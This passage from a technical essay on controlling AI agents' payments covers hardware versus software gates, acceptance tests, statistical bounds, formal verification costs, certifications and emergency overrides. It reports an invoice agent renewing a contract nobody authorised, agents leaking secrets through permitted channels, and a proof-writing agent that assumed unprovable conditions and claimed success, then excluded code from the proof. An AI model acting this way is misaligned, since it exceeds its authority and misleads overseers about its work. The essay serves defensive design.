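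Companies sell both hardware and software controls, but none of the vendors discussed here earns money when a business instead changes a setting at its bank. SiliconANGLE (2026) interviewed staff of Dell and Intel, who promoted security that starts in the chip. Reuters' *Why future-proofing enterprise endpoints starts in hardware* is a promotional article for Dell computers with AMD's security processor. Yubico sells keys, and AWS and Google rent out HSMs. On the software side, OpenAI benefits if customers believe they can deploy agents safely with familiar controls. Trend Micro, which sells security software, recommends inspecting what agents' tool calls mean and notes that the market for such tools is growing. NVIDIA profits from both approaches, because it gives away OpenShell and sells the hardware that Sentry needs.

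Each side is right about some of the six classes of gated party. Hardware adds almost no protection against a mistaken agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a contract. An HSM would sign that payment like any other unless a rule required approval, and somebody would have to write that rule in software.

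The same limit applies when text misleads an agent. Trend Micro praises OpenShell for running its checks outside the agent's process, but notes that if the policy allows traffic to a billing service, OpenShell does not check what action the request would trigger there. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* found this weakness in its own tests. The isolation blocked all 151 attempts to make outside connections, but a secret still left through a permitted file or web destination when the agent passed it as ordinary data. Enforcing the same rule in a chip would not have prevented the leak.

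The talk's argument applies better to an agent that searches for another route, because such an agent may well take over its own runtime. But a broker on another machine, or a rule at the bank, is software outside the agent's trust boundary. Some software gates draw that boundary badly. In Wang's prototype, the storage service accepts a receipt from the caller without checking the gate's database, so anyone with the service's shared credential could invent a receipt and skip the gate. Wang acknowledges this and limits the prototype to trusted callers. The gate could prevent forgery by signing its receipts, which needs no special hardware as long as the caller can't reach the signing key.

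The case for hardware is stronger against an insider with administrator rights, because an HSM can keep her from copying the key. However, the bank's second authorisation also stops her, using software she does not administer. If no outside party is willing to check approvals, the company needs the HSM and should give control of it to someone else.

The company needs either hardware protection or a mandatory check on a machine that the host machine's operator does not run to prevent that operator from bypassing the gate. *Before the Tool Call* lists non-bypassability as a required property but leaves the platform to enforce it. That is sound only if the company can trust whoever runs the platform.

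If the owner has physical access to the machine, software at the bank is enough to control payments, but only hardware can stop a training run on the owner's own chips. Hardware is also the least proven option against such an owner, as the physical attacks on TEEs showed.

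## Testing the gate and keeping it in force

The payment company now has security keys for its three approvers, a rule at the bank, and a payment service that holds the bank key. It still has to test whether these parts together stop an unapproved payment, and then keep them working through outages, upgrades and staff changes.

### Acceptance tests

Each acceptance test states a property of the gate and a result that anyone can check. Wang advises taking the expected results from an independent source, because a developer who forgot to handle yen in the gate will also forget to test for it. Testers can send money between two of the company's own accounts, so the company loses no money if the gate fails to block a payment.

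| Property | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Without approval there is no effect | Requests a $48,200 payment with no token, then with a token from an unregistered key | Two refusals and no debit |
| The gate refuses a changed action | Gets a payment approved, then changes one field at a time | A refusal for every field |
| The gate refuses a second use | Presents one token twice, then to several workers at once, then asks for another token for the same approval | One debit in total |
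| The gate refuses an expired or withdrawn approval | Presents one token after its expiry time and another after the manager has withdrawn her approval | Two refusals and no debit |
| Loss of any dependency blocks the payment | Stops the policy service, the approval service, the token database and the purchasing system, one at a time | No debit, and an error message within an agreed time |
| No listed route works with the gate switched off | Stops the payment service and tries every route on the company's list | No debit |
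| A properly approved payment goes through | Sends ordinary approved payments | One debit each, to the right account |

The last test is there because a gate that refuses everything would pass all the others.

The tester should read the result from the bank's records, since the gate's own log will not show a payment that bypassed it. In his fault tests, Wang counted a blocked write as absent when his storage program had no record of it. He notes that this is weaker evidence than checking the storage itself.

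Some of these tests are easy to run too narrowly. Wang tested expiry by moving the gate's clock forward, which shows that the gate compares times correctly but not that its clock is right, so the company should also let a token expire in real time. It should slow each dependency down as well as stop it, because a program may handle a timeout differently from a broken connection. It should also restore yesterday's copy of the token database and present a token used since that copy was made. Wang would halt a rollout if restoring the system made used approvals valid again.

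When testing with the gate switched off, the tester must use the agent's and staff's real accounts and credentials. A clean test account would not have the old bank password still in one of the agent's scripts. Companies sometimes run a new gate in shadow mode first, where it records what it would have decided but blocks nothing. Wang recommends this for finding mistakes in how the gate reads actions, but shadow mode cannot show that the gate prevents anything.

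The company can also test its tests by removing one check at a time from a copy of the gate and rerunning them. When Wang removed the check that a receipt existed, 80 of his 1,360 bad requests got through. If the company removes a check and every test still passes, the tests never exercised that check.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose the gate wrongly releases a bad request with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

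(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Average failures in 500 bad requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 15 |
| 750 | 0.4% | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.05 |

The trials have to be independent, which is harder to achieve than running many of them. Wang's full set of checks let through none of 1,360 bad requests, so the formula gives a bound of 0.22 per cent (Wang reports 0.28 per cent because he uses a two-sided interval). But he made those requests from 68 designs, each adapted to four kinds of action and repeated five times. If all 20 versions of a design succeed or fail together, there were effectively only 68 trials, and the bound is 4.4 per cent.

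The bound also applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the trials, whereas a fraudster chooses which requests to send. Suppose the gate misreads one account-number format that appears in one request in a million. A run of 750 random trials has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. A fraudster who discovers the format can use it in every request, and the gate will fail every time. Leong's automated attacker similarly searched for wordings that got past prompt defences.

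Running more random trials is a slow way to find such a case. The company will probably learn more by testing amounts at the rule's limit, such as $10,000 and $10,000.01, and by asking someone outside the team to read the code. To show that the gate works correctly for every request, the company needs a proof.

### Proving the check correct, and what it costs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input. For the payment service, the company might want to prove that for every request r and every state s of the records,

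release(r, s) ⇒ s contains a valid, unused approval that matches r.

Software checks the proof, but people still have to read the specification and decide whether "valid" and "matches" mean what the company intends. The proof covers only payments that the verified program releases, so it does not replace the test with the gate switched off.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly code (*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026)). Building it took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20 (Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The whole effort cost $362 per line, or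 roughly $3 million. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel built the same way would cost $127 per line.

Students had used the kernel, and others had begun adapting it to another processor, before the proof of the C code began in earnest. That work had uncovered 16 defects, and the proof uncovered another 144, mostly typing errors, misreadings of the specification, and changes made in one place but not in another. Many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

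Building and proving a 5,600-line gateway, the size of Pollishetty and Cargill's, would cost $0.7 million to $2 million at $127 to $362 per line. A 500-line check would cost $64,000 to $181,000. These per-line prices come from one kernel and apply only roughly to a payment gate, but they give a company a financial reason to keep the check small and separate from the rest of its accounting software.

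The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware, start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache management are correct, which a buyer could miss. The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, and removing that assumption took another two person-years.

AI agents have since made writing proofs much less work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, including the time to build their framework. Agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The researchers designed the overall plan and wrote instructions for the agents that were about three times as long as their paper.

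The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, one of which resembles a common fault in gates. Two parts of the kernel wrote to the same output device, and each first checked that the device had room. The proof of each part succeeded on its own, but the proof of the whole system failed because both parts could check at the same moment and then overfill the device. Similarly, a company that verifies its payment service and its treasury upload tool separately could miss that the two together can exceed a shared daily limit.

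The 102 days are not directly comparable with seL4's 20 person-years, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich built on existing models and proof libraries and their theorem covers less. It does not show that the system keeps making progress or that one program cannot learn another's data. The seL4 team did prove that their kernel can keep programs' information separate.

An even faster project shows how much the choice of theorem matters. One researcher guided AI agents through writing and verifying a small JavaScript engine in four weeks, with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof (Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*). The theorem rules out crashes for every input, but it doesn't guarantee that the engine computes the right answer, so the engine could still make a well-formed write of the wrong data. A payment service with only that guarantee could pay the wrong account without crashing. Ebner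 has not yet released the proof, so nobody else can check it.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes what can go wrong when agents write both the code and the proof. He had agents write security software in a language designed for verification. He spent about six hours supervising their work on one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. This is a 40-fold reduction in time, or about 20-fold if he counts his own review and preparation. He calls this single comparison illustrative.

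Two of his defects passed every proof. In a program for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two inputs to the calculation of a session key, and nobody had specified their order. The mistake was found only when the program failed to exchange messages with an existing one. The other defect was in an encoding routine that was correct for the smallest of several settings but wrong for the larger ones. Published test values for those settings exposed it. A payment company could make the same kind of mistake if it proved that its gate compares two digests but left the currency out of both.

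The agent also cheated by telling the proof tool to assume conditions it could not prove, then reporting success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded whole sections of code from the proof. The remedy is to prevent the agent from changing what it has to prove. The proof-writing system in Afonso, Lynce and colleagues (2026), *ProofCoder*, keeps the theorem fixed and rejects placeholders for missing steps. It solved 60 per cent of 280 difficult tasks, compared with 47 per cent for the previous best system, at about half the cost. Some of the unsolved tasks may have no proof.

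On this evidence, a company with a few hundred lines of checking code can reasonably ask for a price quote, which would have been extravagant for a payment gate in 2014. It should spend part of the savings on someone who can read the specification.

### What a certificate covers

Vendors of security hardware rarely offer a proof of their product, but they often offer a certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or programs that store and use keys. It has four levels:

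| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved cryptography and ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and a login for each role |
| 3 | A response to tampering that erases keys, and a login for each individual |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole module, protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and more than one login factor |

These levels are useful evidence of whether someone can extract the payment key, but they don't show whether the manager approved invoice 7731, so even an HSM certified at Level 4 needs a separate check of her approval. The certificate covers only particular hardware and firmware versions, and only when the module runs in its approved mode. A security update can therefore make the device safer but leave it outside the certificate. The company should also check which standard a certificate falls under,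 because NIST had set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to a historical list.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating many kinds of product. The vendor writes a security target stating what the product protects, against whom, and under what assumptions, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory checked, not how much the product protects, so an EAL4 product with a demanding security target may be more useful than an EAL6 product with an easy one. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate under a profile that assumed a non-hostile, well-managed community of users. That assumption would exclude most of the attackers a payment gate has to stop.

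Evaluation at the higher evaluation assurance levels (EALs) is expensive. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for EAL6, or about $8.7 million for its kernel. Klein and colleagues point out that even EAL7 does not require a formal link between a product's design and its code.

Laboratories can also miss flaws. In 2024 the security firm NinjaLab disclosed one in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. The flaw let someone with physical access and specialised equipment copy keys from security devices, including the YubiKey 5. By NinjaLab's count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Newer YubiKeys do not have the flaw, but owners cannot update the firmware on old ones, so the company should check the firmware version on any spare key in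 its safe.

### When the gate is down

A payment service that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If it fails closed, no large payment goes out during those hours. If a payment needs five such services at once and they fail independently, all five are working only 99.5 per cent of the time (0.999⁵), and the outages add up to about 44 hours a year.

If 500 large payments a year arrive at random times, 8.8 hours of outages a year would delay one payment every two years on average, and 44 hours would delay two or three a year. Most suppliers can wait an afternoon for payment. If the gate failed open instead, random outages would let the same few payments through unchecked, but an intruder who can overload the policy service can choose when an outage happens and have a hundred payments ready.

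Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers, has a setting for this choice named `failurePolicy`. Before Kubernetes accepts a change, it can send it to an outside checking service called an admission webhook. If the webhook returns an error or doesn't answer in time, `Fail` rejects the change and `Ignore` lets it continue. The current version of the interface defaults to `Fail`, while an earlier trial version defaulted to `Ignore`. An explicit refusal from the webhook blocks the change under both settings, so an operator who tests only refusals cannot tell which one is in force.

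Failing closed can also prevent a repair. If the webhook has to approve every program that starts, nothing can approve the webhook's own restart after a crash. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises operators to exempt the part of the system where the webhook runs. Programs started there bypass the gate, so operators have to restrict who can start them. The payment company would face the same problem if its approval service had to approve its own updates.

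A second copy of the payment service reduces outages, provided both copies use the same record of spent tokens. The company also has to plan for the hours after an outage. Tokens issued before the outage will have expired, and the finance manager may return to a queue of 30 payments. Sorting the queue by due date and telling the suppliers at the end to expect a delay would keep her from approving all 30 in ten minutes.

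### An emergency override

Now and then a payment cannot wait, for example a customs charge on parts without which the factory will stop. If the company has no planned way to make such a payment during an outage, staff will improvise one, and they may leave it in place afterwards. A planned emergency override could work like this:

1. An employee names the payment and explains why it cannot wait. The override covers that one payment and does not open a period of free access.
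2. Two of the three approvers, neither of them the employee who asked, compare the account number with the supplier's contract and authorise the payment at the bank. They use the bank's own app, which does not depend on the company's payment service.
3. The authority ends after one hour or one payment, whichever comes first.
4. The bank immediately alerts all three approvers and a director. The administrators of the payment service cannot switch this alert off.
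5. On the next working day, someone who took no part checks the payment against the invoice and asks why the normal gate was unavailable.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, describes Google's practice for such cases, called "breakglass". It recommends monitoring every use closely, testing the mechanism regularly and limiting access to very few people, usually the team responsible for keeping the service running. For access to its own network, Google also limits breakglass to particular physical locations. A related Google Cloud product, Binary Authorization, controls whether a program may start. An operator can override it by adding a special label to the request, and the system then records the override in an audit log.

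Reviewing an audit log afterward works better for software than for payments, because an engineer can usually remove a bad program within minutes, while a wire transfer may be impossible to reverse. The payment company should therefore require two people to approve each transfer before the money moves.

The book also warns that breakglass must stay rare, since frequent legitimate use makes malicious use hard to notice. If the override is quicker than the normal approval, people will find reasons to use it. An intruder might cause an outage, hoping that hurried staff will use the override and check less carefully, so the company should skip any other step before it skips comparing the account number.

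Programmers sometimes accidentally build an override by having the payment service retry a failed payment without the check. Wang warns that such a fallback, hidden in the ordinary retry code, defeats the gate. The dependency tests should catch it if the tester leaves each service off long enough for the retries to begin.

### Treating changes as gated actions

Every change to the policy, the keys or the gate's software needs an approval at least as strong as the one for the largest payment. The company can use its existing approval system by turning each change into a canonical action. For a policy change, the action contains the complete old and new versions. For a new approver, it contains her public key and the limit on what she may approve. For new software, it contains the digest of the exact build, so the server can refuse to install any other, much as Binary Authorization for Borg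 blocks unreviewed programs.

Approvers need to see what a change would do, which is hard to judge from the settings alone. The company can run the proposed rules on last year's payments and list the ones that would no longer have needed approval. A seemingly small change, such as raising the threshold from $10,000 to $15,000, might have exempted 140 payments worth $1.7 million. If 60 of them went to one supplier, it would be worth asking why before anyone approves the change.

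The company reruns the acceptance tests after each change. It also has to treat a rollback as a change, since the old software may contain a flaw that the new version fixed. Outstanding tokens should stop working when the policy changes, and Wu and colleagues include this among their test cases. When a key changes, the bank also has to stop accepting the old one.

A verified gate must also be proved again after every change. The seL4 team reruns all its proofs automatically after each commit. The effort needed to repair them depended on what the change touched. Local optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call took one day to design and write and about a week to verify. A set of large features that affected the whole kernel took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify again. A company that expects to change its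 payment rules every month should therefore keep them out of the verified program. The proof can cover the approval-token comparison, which rarely changes, while tests and a solver such as Z3 cover the rules.

Waiting for two approvers before installing an urgent security fix leaves a known flaw open, but skipping them lets an intruder use urgency as an excuse to avoid approval. The override procedure also works here, with two approvers on short notice and a review the next day. If nobody can install the fix safely in time, the company can stop the payment service and make urgent supplier payments through the bank.

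### Signs that the gate is decaying

A gate that passes every test can become useless within a year even if nobody attacks it. Staff leave, a new subsidiary brings its own bank account, and a supplier complains until somebody grants it an exemption. The company can watch for this decline with a few regular measurements.

| Sign | How to measure it | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payments without matching approvals | Compare every debit above $10,000 with the gate's receipts each morning | A route around the gate |
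| Growing exceptions | Track the share of money that goes out under exemptions and overrides | The rule no longer fits the business, or people are avoiding it |
| Many payments just below the threshold | Count those between $9,000 and $10,000 | Someone is splitting invoices |
| Approvals too fast to have been read | Record the time between opening a request and approving it | The approver has stopped checking |
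| No refusals for months | Send a payment without approval every week and confirm that the gate refuses it | The gate may not be running |

The morning comparison is the most valuable of these because it can reveal a bypass that nobody foresaw. It has to start from the bank's statement, which someone who does not administer the gate should download. A debit without a receipt is an emergency, and two debits for one receipt mean the company has paid twice. A receipt without a debit usually means the payment service crashed before contacting the bank, but someone still has to confirm this before the supplier complains.

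Exemptions need an expiry date. If each one ends after 90 days unless two people renew it, exemptions that nobody remembers the reason for will lapse. The company should check how much money the exemptions cover as well as how many there are, since one for the largest supplier may matter more than 20 small ones.

If reading an invoice properly takes about three minutes and the manager's median approval time falls to six seconds, she is almost certainly not reading the invoices. A long approval time is weaker evidence that she is reading, because she may have opened the request and left her desk. Requiring her to wait 30 seconds before the button works would raise the median without making her more attentive.

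A more direct measure is to put test requests with a wrong account number into her queue, after telling her that such tests exist. The payment service has to recognise these requests and refuse to pay them even if she approves. Suppose she catches 14 of 20 in a year. Her detection rate, the q in the earlier formula for deciding which payments need approval, is then about 70 per cent, although with so few tests the true rate could be from 46 to 88 per cent. If it falls from one year to the next, the company should first look at how many requests she receives. Raising the threshold for well-known suppliers, or sharing the queue with the controller, may improve her checking of the remaining requests more than reminding her to be careful.
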